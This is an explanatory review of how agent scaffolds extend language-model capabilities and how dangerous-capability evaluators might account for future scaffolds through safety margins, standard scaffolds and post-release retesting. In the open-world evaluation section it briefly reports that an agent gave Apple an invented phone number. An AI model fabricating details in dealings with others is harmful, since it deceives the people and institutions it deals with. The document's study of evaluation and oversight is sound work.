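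The types of error changed as well. With GLM4.5-air, mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, but failures from cut-off or badly formatted output rose from 11 to 90. In 60 of the 126 remaining errors, the agent chose the operators in the wrong order. Even with external memory, the decision module still has to find the right place in a long expression.

### Splitting a task into nested calls

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies a scaffold with only two operations. A *call* pauses the current context and opens a new one that contains only a sub-question. A *return* closes that new context and passes back only the answer. A sub-question can lead to further calls, so paused contexts accumulate, but the model reads only the active context and the paused ones can be stored on disk.

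Their main theorem concerns contexts whose size is proportional to S, where S is at least the length of the input. In a context of that size, a model can solve any problem that takes up to about 2^S steps if it can make enough nested calls, but only problems that take up to about S² steps if it uses one unbroken chain of thought. Nested calls can therefore exponentially reduce the context that a long computation needs.

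The proof works backwards through the computation. The model finds what was in square p of a Turing machine's tape at step t by solving a few subproblems about step t − 1, each in its own context. Those depend on subproblems about step t − 2, and so on back to the start. Each context has to hold only the input and the two numbers t and p. In a computation of a billion steps, t takes 30 binary digits, whereas an unbroken chain would need about a billion tokens.

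This saving in context requires many more calls. The number of paused contexts can grow as large as the number of steps in the computation, and the same question may come up repeatedly. If every question leads to three more and the scaffold doesn't save the answers, a computation of only 20 steps takes about 3.5 billion calls. Saving answers reduces the repetition, but the basic scaffold in the theorem doesn't save them. Nested calls also don't shorten the text that a call has to read. If the answer is a single sentence in a very long document, something still has to find it.

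The benefit of recursion depends on how deep the calls can go. Yang and colleagues compare three arrangements in which the context grows as a power of the input length. An unbroken chain of thought can solve the problems in P. Summarising old text or using recursion with a fixed number of levels extends this to all problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Recursion with unlimited levels extends it to all problems solvable in exponential time. Yang and colleagues also proved that, apart from any computing its tools do, no scaffold with the same context size can do fundamentally better, so in principle an elaborate agent framework has no advantage over the two simple operations.

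They tested the idea by training a small transformer to evaluate positions in Go on a 4 × 4 board. It learned from an exact solver's search records and was tested on reproducing such a record for a new position. On searches longer than any in training, the recursive version reproduced 38.5 percent of the records, compared with 1.0 percent for an ordinary chain of thought and 5.6 percent for a method that erases old reasoning and keeps summaries. The comparison is fair because all three methods used the same architecture and the same solver's records.

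Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model to solve logic puzzles by recursive search. It answered 64 percent of the hard puzzles correctly, compared with 51.4 percent for the far larger Qwen3-235B and 50 percent for guessing. This is weaker evidence for recursion because the small model was fine-tuned on such puzzles, while the larger one was only prompted.

Recursion may have benefits beyond saving context. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), it made little difference when the test problems resembled the training problems and data was plentiful. On longer problems, accuracy fell sharply with an ordinary chain of thought, while the recursive model stayed accurate. A model that sees the whole chain can learn a shortcut, such as copying an intermediate value that happened to equal the final answer throughout training.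 A fresh context hides that value, so the model has to solve the sub-question itself.

### The prompt as a variable

The recursive language models of Zhang and colleagues apply similar ideas to existing models. The scaffold stores the long prompt as a variable in a Python session, where the model's code can inspect it and send pieces to further model calls. The model's context initially contains only a few facts about the prompt, such as its length and first few words, and the scaffold adds only a short extract of anything the code prints. When the code sets a variable named "Final", the scaffold returns its value as the answer.

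Many agents can delegate work to sub-agents, but they have to write out each request in words. Here, a few lines of code can loop over 10,000 lines of text and send a separate question about each line. The answer can also be longer than the context window, because the code can assemble it from stored pieces.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on tasks that make different demands. CodeQA asks multiple-choice questions about large collections of program files. BrowseComp-Plus requires combining facts from several documents in a set of 1,000, which totals 6 to 11 million tokens. In OOLONG, the answer depends on almost every line of the input, and in OOLONG-Pairs on almost every pair of lines. The table gives GPT-5's scores out of 100, with the average cost per question where reported. "Depth" is the number of levels of calls allowed below the main model.

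| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Summarising agent | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the prompt in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, depth 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
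| Recursive, depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

On BrowseComp-Plus, most of the gain comes from keeping the prompt outside the context window. An ordinary coding agent with the documents in a file did slightly better than the recursive scaffold. On OOLONG-Pairs, by contrast, GPT-5 alone scored almost nothing even though the inputs, at about 32,000 tokens, fit easily in its 272,000-token window. The task required too many comparisons, and the score rose from 43.9 to 76.0 as the scaffold allowed more levels of calls.

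The cost of recursive runs varied widely. The typical run cost less than a direct call to the model, but in some runs the model struggled to find an answer, and these raised the average cost. At depth 1, the standard deviation of the cost on OOLONG was $0.85, about twice the average.

Deeper recursion also needs a model that can handle it. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, saw its OOLONG score fall from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2, although its BrowseComp-Plus score rose from 44.7 to 68.0. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to errors in the model's code, which spread when its recursive calls also have to write code.

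A scaffold that raises a model's overall score can lower its scores in some subjects, even if the model is strong. On LongCoT-Mini, a set of long reasoning problems, the recursive scaffold raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7 to 50.6 percent. Its chess score rose from 36.6 to 93.0, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0 to 5.6 and its computer science score from 40.4 to 11.0. When the prompt included hints on how to split up the problems, the score in every subject was higher than without the scaffold, and the overall score reached 65.6 percent. An evaluator who tested only mathematics without the hints would have concluded that the scaffold was harmful and missed the gains from a better prompt.

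Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of the study with two other open models and added a second level of recursion:

| Task and model | No scaffold | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one phrase, DeepSeek v3.2 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Finding one phrase, Kimi K2 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| OOLONG, Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

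The second level never improved a score, and it made the system much slower. DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds to find a phrase without the scaffold, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. In one depth-2 run, the model answered a question about "magic numbers" hidden in the text by giving the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead.

These results come from a single run of 20 questions per condition, so the drop from 85 to 70 percent amounts to three questions. DeepSeek's score of zero on OOLONG is also misleading, because Wang found that the model had worked out the answers but wrote long explanations instead of using the required format. At least part of its apparent gain from recursion therefore came from better formatting. Kimi K2's results are more informative, because they show that a model that can already handle a long text may do worse when a scaffold makes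 it work through code.

### Many short attempts

Repeated sampling also gives a model more computation, but the attempts run in parallel, so none can build on another. *Let Me Think!* examines whether many short chains of thought can replace one long one. In its task, the model gets a list of links and a starting point and has to decide which of two end points the start is connected to, so guessing is right half the time.

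If TC0 does not contain L, one chain whose length grows as a power of the network's size can solve the task, but a majority vote over many chains of fixed length stays close to guessing, even if the number of chains also grows as a power of the network's size. A TC0 circuit can compute anything a chain of fixed length can, and the vote adds only one majority gate, so a TC0 circuit can also compute the result of the vote.

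A second result gives a sharper threshold, using a simplified model in which each written step looks up the neighbours of one point. In a network of two separate paths, each with L links, a chain that makes L − 1 look-ups always finds the answer. A chain that makes (L − 2)/2 or fewer is right exactly half the time, so voting among such chains can't improve the result. Nobody has proved that the simplified model describes real transformers, although the experiments fit it well.

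In those experiments, small transformers searched networks with short routes, long routes and dead ends. On the largest networks, a model trained to write out its whole search, including the wrong turns, found a correct route every time. A model trained to write only the shortest route did about as well as choosing at random at every fork, which succeeds once in 768 attempts. At that rate, it takes more than 500 attempts to have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

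Three open reasoning models, each with 32 billion parameters, all needed roughly 1,000 tokens of reasoning before they did noticeably better than guessing. Extra attempts helped little below that length. Once the chains were long enough, using extra compute for more attempts helped more than using it for longer chains. For an evaluator with a fixed budget, this suggests giving each attempt enough tokens first, then adding more attempts.

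Fine-tuning can lengthen the chains. A model trained to write only direct routes solved 21 percent of a set of medium-sized networks. After four rounds of further training on its own correct answers, it solved 92 percent, and its chains had grown longer because it had learned to recover from wrong turns.

### Which addition removes which limit

"Scaffolding" covers several different resources, and adding more of one may not help with a task that needs another. A model that fails in 100 short attempts might succeed in one long one, and a model that fails even then might only need a file for its notes. A report that a model failed "with scaffolding" is hard to interpret unless it lists which resources the model had and how much of each it could use.

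| Limit | What removes it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Too few sequential steps in one pass | Written steps | At least one pass per step, and the whole chain must fit in the window |
| Too little room for intermediate results | External memory in a loop | Many calls, growing storage and more formatting errors |
| Unreliable exact calculation | Tools that run code | Success may reflect the tool more than the model |
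| A computation too long for one context | Nested calls | Possibly enormous numbers of calls, and errors that spread between levels |
| An input longer than the window | Keeping the input in a file or variable | The model must write working code, and costs vary widely |
| Bad luck in a single attempt | Repeated sampling | Tokens for every attempt and a way to recognise success; too few sequential steps remain a limit |

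## Three proposals for testing a model that others will scaffold

Developers often rely on an *inability argument* when they release a model that has failed a test for dangerous abilities. They argue that the model lacks the ability because the test drew out its best performance and nobody will soon get much more out of it. This argument doesn't depend on safeguards, which users might get around. But a better scaffold can overturn both the claim that the test drew out the model's best and the claim that nobody will soon do much better.

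### What an inability argument assumes

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an argument of this kind for cyberattacks. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable, and operators of nuclear plants and railways have long written them. The risk in the paper's example is that a technical non-expert could use the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. Nobody can test this directly, so the developer chooses *proxy tasks*, such as challenges to find a string hidden in a computer system. The developer then has to show that the model can't raise a non-expert's performance on these tasks to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

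The conclusion holds only if the evaluators drew out enough of the model's ability. How much is enough depends on the attacker's resources. Under the most demanding standard, evaluators give the model tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning, and keep revising them until they see no more spurious failures and further work improves results little.

All of that concerns what people can do with the model on the day of the test. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adds the premise that AI systems will stay incapable "even as they learn or are modified during the deployment window". Later scaffolding threatens this premise most directly, and a model's failure on a test before release is only indirect evidence for it.

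Their standard version of the argument also relies on fine-tuning to bring out what a model can do. Fine-tuning helps when the model has never learned a task, but it can't add layers or storage. A fine-tuned model that fails may therefore still succeed once it has space to write out intermediate steps or a file for notes.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, expect early safety cases to argue that a model is unable to cause unacceptable harm, but they think models will eventually cross the capability thresholds if progress continues. Developers will then have to argue that a capable model won't cause such harm. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 as a "High" model with added safeguards is an example. For abilities a model still seems to lack, researchers have proposed three ways to account for scaffolds that don't exist yet.

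### Elicit hard and keep a margin

The most direct response is to try hard to make the model succeed, then assume that others will do somewhat better. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, recommend that evaluators use the best enhancements available and treat the result as a lower bound. They also suggest a *safety margin*, so that protective measures start below the level of ability considered dangerous. For example, a developer could count a task as passed at a lower success rate.

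To choose the size of a margin, a developer needs an estimate of how much later improvements might add. Davidson and colleagues measure this with the *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match an improvement made after training. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
2. Measure the score of an equally trained model with the enhancement.
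3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a model would reach the higher score without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

They took their figures from published papers rather than running experiments. Where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it, they divided the larger model's training compute by the smaller one's to get a lower bound on the gain from the enhancement. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train and Toolformer about 1.5 × 10²², so the gain was more than 20.

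In other cases they assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. For example, an improved method of training a checker for mathematical solutions raised scores by 8 points. A model with about 200 times the training compute scored 20 points higher, so the improved method was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each run, compared with before |
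|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | About 0.1% | Same |
| Chain of thought | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained checker | More than 26 on one mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| An agent that explores and revises several attempts (LATS) | More than 10 on one programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
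| Searching through a tree of partial solutions | Not enough data | None | 100 times |

Most enhancements in the survey had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Epoch AI's summary, which has the same title, gives a typical range of 5 to 30. Fine-tuning for an enhancement usually cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training, so a great many people can afford to improve a leading model that only a few companies could afford to train.

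Suppose the score on some benchmark rises by 12 points each time training compute grows tenfold. A gain of g is then worth 12 × log₁₀ g points, so a gain of 5 adds about 8.4 points and a gain of 20 adds about 15.6. If a model scores 38 and the capability threshold is 50, a gain of 5 leaves it below the threshold at 46.4, while a gain of 20 takes it above the threshold to 53.6. Both gains are ordinary in the survey, so the release decision would depend on which figure the developer chose.

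The unit can mislead because a large gain may mean only that extra training does little for the task. On a benchmark where tenfold compute adds only 4 points, the same improvement of 8.4 points counts as a gain of about 126. For one combination of methods on a mathematics benchmark, the straight-line assumption gave a gain of 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues say some of these estimates look implausibly high.

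Relying on other people's results caused more problems. Two of the comparisons involve models from different families, which differ in more than compute. The figure for chain of thought is probably too high, because it comes from a large model that was trained too little for its size, and newer models showed smaller gains. Researchers also tend to report benchmarks where their own method does well.

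The unit's main weakness for agents is that it has no meaning when a model can't attempt the task without a scaffold. A bare model can't run commands on a simulated network, so no amount of training compute would let it match the agent. Davidson and colleagues therefore give no figure for many of the scaffolds they describe. They suggest comparing agents with other agents but found little data for that. The range of 5 to 20 comes mostly from prompts, tools and fine-tuning applied to models from 2023 or earlier, so it is a weak basis for a margin on an agent's cyberattack score today.

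Builders can also use several enhancements at once, and it is unclear how the gains combine. If three enhancements each have a gain of 5 and the gains multiply, the total is 125, which is worth about 25 points on the example benchmark. But two enhancements often fix the same failures. If written steps fix 15 failures and a calculator fixes 12, 10 of them the same, the two together fix 17 rather than 27.

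Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns of this kind, though they found too few studies to check. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, is a suggestive case. As its developers added six techniques one after another, the share of problems solved by a one-billion-parameter model rose from 6.7 to 12.2 percent, but three of the six additions lowered it slightly. Returns can also increase, because a task may need both long working and a store for results, and then neither helps until the model has both.

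Some researchers have tried to forecast future gains instead of assuming they will resemble past ones. In a draft for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, Eli and Joel extended the survey into a trend over time. They call their rates very rough and conclude that the data are insufficient without experiments on how enhancements combine.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, had far more data, with scores for about 7,000 models. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2 percent of models exceed after fine-tuning and similar work. They then checked whether this boundary held for models released in the following period, usually three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models scoring within the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98 percent.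 In mathematics, newer models kept raising the boundary. The margin may therefore need to be wider for some abilities than for others.

These forecasts cover further training, not agent scaffolds, and Zhang, Jin and colleagues warn that a new kind of method could move the boundary. The boundary also deliberately leaves out the best 2 percent so that a few outliers don't distort it, but one exceptionally good scaffold may be the danger an evaluator is looking for.

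Supporters of this approach worry that they can't see everything other people are doing. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching public leaderboards for agents to learn which techniques work on similar models. But they acknowledge that some builders keep improvements to themselves, and that a state could fine-tune a model on a private collection of software flaws. They propose setting the thresholds conservatively enough that a hidden improvement would not produce a dangerous ability. That works if the hidden improvement is smaller than the margin, but the available data don't show how large it could be.

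### Use one simple scaffold

Other evaluators run every model in the same simple scaffold instead of searching for the best one. The main leaderboard for SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real bugs in software projects, lists complete agents. To compare the models themselves, the SWE-bench team runs each one in the same small agent, which has only a command line. The team fixes general bugs in this agent and clarifies the prompts, but doesn't tune it to raise scores. Vals AI, which publishes test results, also chose a minimal command-line agent to compare models fairly.

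The main reason to use a fixed scaffold is comparability. If one model scores 60 in its developer's own scaffold and another scores 50 in a plain one, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the models. A fixed scaffold also lets evaluators track progress from one model to the next. In safety testing, this could show that a new model is far more capable than one already in use, even if neither model scores close to its ceiling.

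A simple scaffold is also cheaper. Huang and Sun (2026), in *Does the Harness Matter?*, stripped the general-purpose scaffold OpenClaw down to its core loop. The smaller version reached about the same accuracy at 41 percent lower cost and in 60 percent less time. An evaluator could spend the savings on more attempts or larger token budgets.

A simple scaffold also makes it harder to tune an agent to the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that measures how well a model handles unfamiliar environments, and its organisers initially barred custom scaffolds from the official leaderboard. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent in a known environment with a hand-made scaffold and 0 percent in an unfamiliar one. Much of the 97.1 percent score reflected what the scaffold's designers knew about that environment.

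Supporters can also argue that training will take over much of what scaffolds now do, as it already has with written reasoning. In *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (2026), the blogger micjm used data from the company Ramp to compare 13 models in their native scaffolds and in a generic one. Stronger models tended to lose less performance in the generic scaffold, but the trend explained only about 30 percent of the variation and just missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

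METR usually tests agents in two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the agent takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. In Triframe, it generates several possible actions before each step and carries out the highest-rated one. METR has heard the objection that commercial products such as Claude Code and Codex must do better, because their developers have put so much work into them. It tested this in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) by running Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex and comparing the lengths of the tasks that the agents could complete.

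Neither Claude Code nor Codex had a clear advantage over the scaffold it was compared with. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. The products may have lacked a clear advantage partly because people usually use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help, although there was no user to respond.

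This is reassuring for the two models and the software tasks in the comparison, but METR did not try scaffolds built for a particular kind of attack. The choice between METR's own scaffolds also made some difference in preliminary measurements, where Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. METR expects to repeat the comparison as new models appear.

OpenAI makes the objection more forcefully in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, which reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent on the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI switched to two settings it already uses in its own products, so that the model kept its reasoning and a summary replaced older text. This tripled the score on the public tasks and cut the model's output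 to a sixth. The official scaffold was the same for everyone, but it lacked memory that ordinary users of the model had.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, now has two scaffolds. The standard one lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and the other uses the provider's own memory features. ARC Prize reports the results separately because they "answer different evaluation questions". Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with the standard scaffold and 99.9 percent with the provider's features, and that the higher score cost less to obtain.

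Double reporting suits a public ranking. For a release decision, the higher number matters more, since an attacker will use whatever works. An evaluator who uses only a standard scaffold should at least give the model the features its ordinary users will have. Developers can help. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave outside assessors a guide to setting up Codex.

### Treat the result as provisional

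The remaining proposal is to accept that a failed test can't settle what a model will be able to do, and to test again after release as people build around it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give the strongest version of this premise in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, arguing that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but never upper bounds, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether their elicitation is the best possible. They cite a new scaffold that raised GPT-4 Turbo's success at exploiting one class of software flaw from 5 to 71 percent.

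They concede that, for misuse by people, evaluators' failure to draw out a dangerous ability could show that attackers would fail too, if the evaluators were better at it than the attackers. Evaluators can have real advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training, but they lose this one if the weights leak or the developer publishes them. They also have to make their attempt before release, while attackers can wait for better scaffolds.

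Barnett and Thiergart recommend outside audits with the same access as the developer, including to the best agent scaffolds, along with conservative limits and continuous monitoring for signs that a model is pursuing harmful aims. They don't propose a schedule for retesting. They are sceptical of safety margins that rely on early warning signs, because a warning sign and the dangerous ability could appear together, for example when a new elicitation method brings out both.

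*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of test that would suit reassessment. In an *open-world evaluation*, an agent attempts a long task, usually in a real setting, and researchers read the record of what it did instead of relying on a single score. They may step in when something irrelevant to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA, blocks the agent, whereas an ordinary benchmark would count that as a failure. Benchmarks also include hundreds of tasks, so they have to keep the budget for each one small, while one open-world experiment cost about $20,000.

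In their own experiment, an agent built from Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenClaw had to create a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People stepped in five times, but only once because of the agent's limitations, when it lost track of its login details. According to the logs, the agent also gave Apple an invented phone number.

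Creating and submitting the app cost $25, and checking on Apple's review cost about $975. During the wait, the agent started, without prompting, to delegate the checks to sub-agents and keep shorter memory files, and the cost fell from $35 to $3 an hour. An agent can thus reorganise its own work during a long run, which a short test would miss. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the result four weeks before they published it, because others might soon use agents to submit apps in large numbers.

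The objection Kapoor and colleagues take most seriously is that open-world tests look unscientific. A single success shows that something is possible but not how often it would happen, and results can vary more between runs than between models. Repeating the test a year later wouldn't give a clean comparison either, because the internet changes and an agent might find instructions that weren't there before. Kapoor and colleagues accept these limitations because standardisation is part of what makes benchmarks miss abilities. They want open-world tests to complement benchmarks, and ask researchers to publish the logs, the costs and every human intervention.

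For a reassessment, it may not matter much whether a new success comes from a better scaffold or from new instructions online, since an attacker could use both. A more serious difficulty is that tests of the most dangerous abilities have to stay in simulations, which lose some realism, because nobody can let an agent attack a real power station to find out whether it succeeds.

Someone also has to act on the result of a reassessment. Goemans and colleagues describe how a developer could do this for new kinds of cyberattack that it can't foresee. The developer monitors how people use the model and what attackers are doing, revises the safety case when the evidence changes, and has an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. Davidson and colleagues think that developers who watch for risky enhancements and can block them might need smaller safety margins.

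The main worry here is that the response comes too late. Goemans and colleagues note that harm could spread faster than monitors can react, that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product, and that nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. They say that a full safety case would have to include measures against these problems, and that open models need more foresight before release, but they don't work out the measures. Barnett and Thiergart add that a misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company before any release. They say they have no adequate answer to the question of what should replace tests as the main assurance of safety.

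### What the disagreement depends on

An evaluator could combine all three proposals by running a standard scaffold for comparison, searching intensively for better ones, and testing again after release. How best to divide limited time and money among them depends on facts about scaffolding that theorems about expressive power don't establish.

Margins make sense if later gains are moderate and fairly predictable. A gain of 20 would need a margin of about 16 points on the example benchmark, which a developer could keep. But a jump from 5 to 71 percent would need a margin so wide that hardly any useful model could be released. It also matters whether a scaffold that makes a task possible in principle lets an agent succeed at it often enough to be dangerous.

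The case for a standard scaffold is stronger if the gains from better scaffolding shrink as models improve, because a plain setup would then come close to a model's best performance. METR's comparison gives some support to this, but GPT-6 Astra, a very strong model, still gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 from better memory features.

Evaluators also need to know whether they can find important improvements before outsiders do. If they usually can, most of the budget should go to intensive testing before release. If outsiders usually find them first, more should go to reassessment, provided the developer can learn of a new scaffold and restrict the model before someone uses the scaffold to cause harm.

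## Does power in theory become reliable performance?

The theorems about transformers and scaffolds concern *expressive power*, the set of problems that an architecture could solve with some choice of weights. They don't predict what a released model will do. Training may produce different weights from those in the proof, and even a well-trained model makes occasional mistakes. A single mistake can ruin a long task. An agent may therefore fail at a task well within its expressive power, and sometimes a better scaffold makes it succeed reliably.

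### What training finds

Yang and colleagues analyse an idealised learner that always picks the simplest rule consistent with its training examples, meaning the rule that takes the fewest bits to describe. If the true rule takes k bits and the learner sees n independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

error rate ≤ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

With a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the learner gets at most 0.7 percent of new examples wrong. The formula doesn't depend on how many other rules the architecture could express, so extra expressive power does this learner little harm.

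At an error rate of 0.7 percent per step, a run of 1,000 steps has about one chance in a thousand of containing no error. The guarantee also covers only new examples of the same kind as the training data. Yang and colleagues prove that a model can get every complete chain of thought of that kind right and still fail when given one of the sub-questions by itself. The model has learned a shortcut that takes fewer bits to describe than the correct rule, although its architecture could have represented either.

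### The arithmetic of long runs

Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, an agent gets each one right 99.9 percent of the time, and a single error ruins the result. The chance of success is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. If the scaffold instead makes three independent attempts at each step and takes the majority answer, a step fails only if at least two attempts go wrong. That happens about three times in a million, so the whole run succeeds 99.7 percent of the time.

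| Steps | One attempt per step | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99.97% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 5% |

In this example, tripling the number of calls would be enough for an agent to complete a 10,000-step task, but an evaluator who watches it fail every time might conclude that the task is far beyond it.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. Suppose instead that the agent never fails on 999 of the steps but gives the same wrong answer on the remaining one 60 percent of the time. It then completes the task 40 percent of the time with a single attempt at each step, 35 percent of the time with a majority vote of three, and even less often with more votes.

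Voting also requires a way to tell whether two answers agree. This is easy for a move in a puzzle, but two correct programs may share no lines. The task also has to split into steps that make sense separately. If a step depends on a detail from 500 steps earlier that the scaffold left out of its notes, all three attempts lack the same information and will probably fail together.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because in much real work errors show up later and the agent can fix them.

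### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, two rows of coloured pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river under rules about who may be together. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

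The models had to write out every move, without tools, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On harder ones the reasoning models did better, and beyond a certain size both kinds scored close to zero. The reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, at four pieces of each colour (24 moves) in Checker Jumping, and at three pairs (11 moves) in River Crossing. Giving the models the solution algorithm didn't help. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

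*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blames the design of the test. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for Tower of Hanoi solutions with only 12 or 13 disks, and models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to avoid an overlong answer. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat for three can't carry six or more pairs across under the rules.

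Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the impossible puzzles and the largest Towers of Hanoi, but they stand by their conclusion. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before any output limit. An attempt to shorten the answer would not by itself explain an illegal move.

These figures also imply that individual moves become harder as the puzzle grows. If every move carried the same risk of error, a model that makes its first error around move 40 would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only about half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time.

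Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the explanation about output limits by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still failed at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, so long answers were at most part of the problem. Two copies of the model working together did worse and often moved disks back and forth endlessly. The number of moves is evidently a poor measure of difficulty, since in River Crossing the model solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take about 200 moves, but had trouble with five pairs and a boat for three.

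The other main objection concerns tools. Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. *The STAR-XAI Protocol* (2025) cites a similar reply by Khan and colleagues, who argue that the models collapse because the test doesn't let them act as agents. Shojaee and colleagues answer that they wanted to study the models' own reasoning, much as a teacher may ban software from an exam on integration. That is a fair reason for their experiment, but an evaluator of dangerous abilities still needs to know how the models perform with tools.

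A more controlled experiment also supports the use of tools. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) gave models part of a randomly generated logical formula and a set of examples, and asked for the formula's next term. To identify it, a model has to work out the effect of all the known terms on each example and cancel it. Without tools, accuracy collapsed as the number of known terms grew, and sooner in smaller models. Even small models avoided this collapse when they could write and run code. The prompt contained all the necessary information, so the models without tools had failed at carrying out the calculation.

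### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a relatively small model that does not belong to the reasoning models, and gave it no tools. Their scaffold repeats four steps:

1. It gives the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asks for one move and the resulting position.
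2. It discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format.
3. It collects replies until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
4. It passes the winning position to the next call.

If the model is right with probability p and has only one wrong answer to choose from, the chance of completing s steps with a required lead of k votes is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, a million-step task succeeds about 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for a simple majority of three votes. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes per step.

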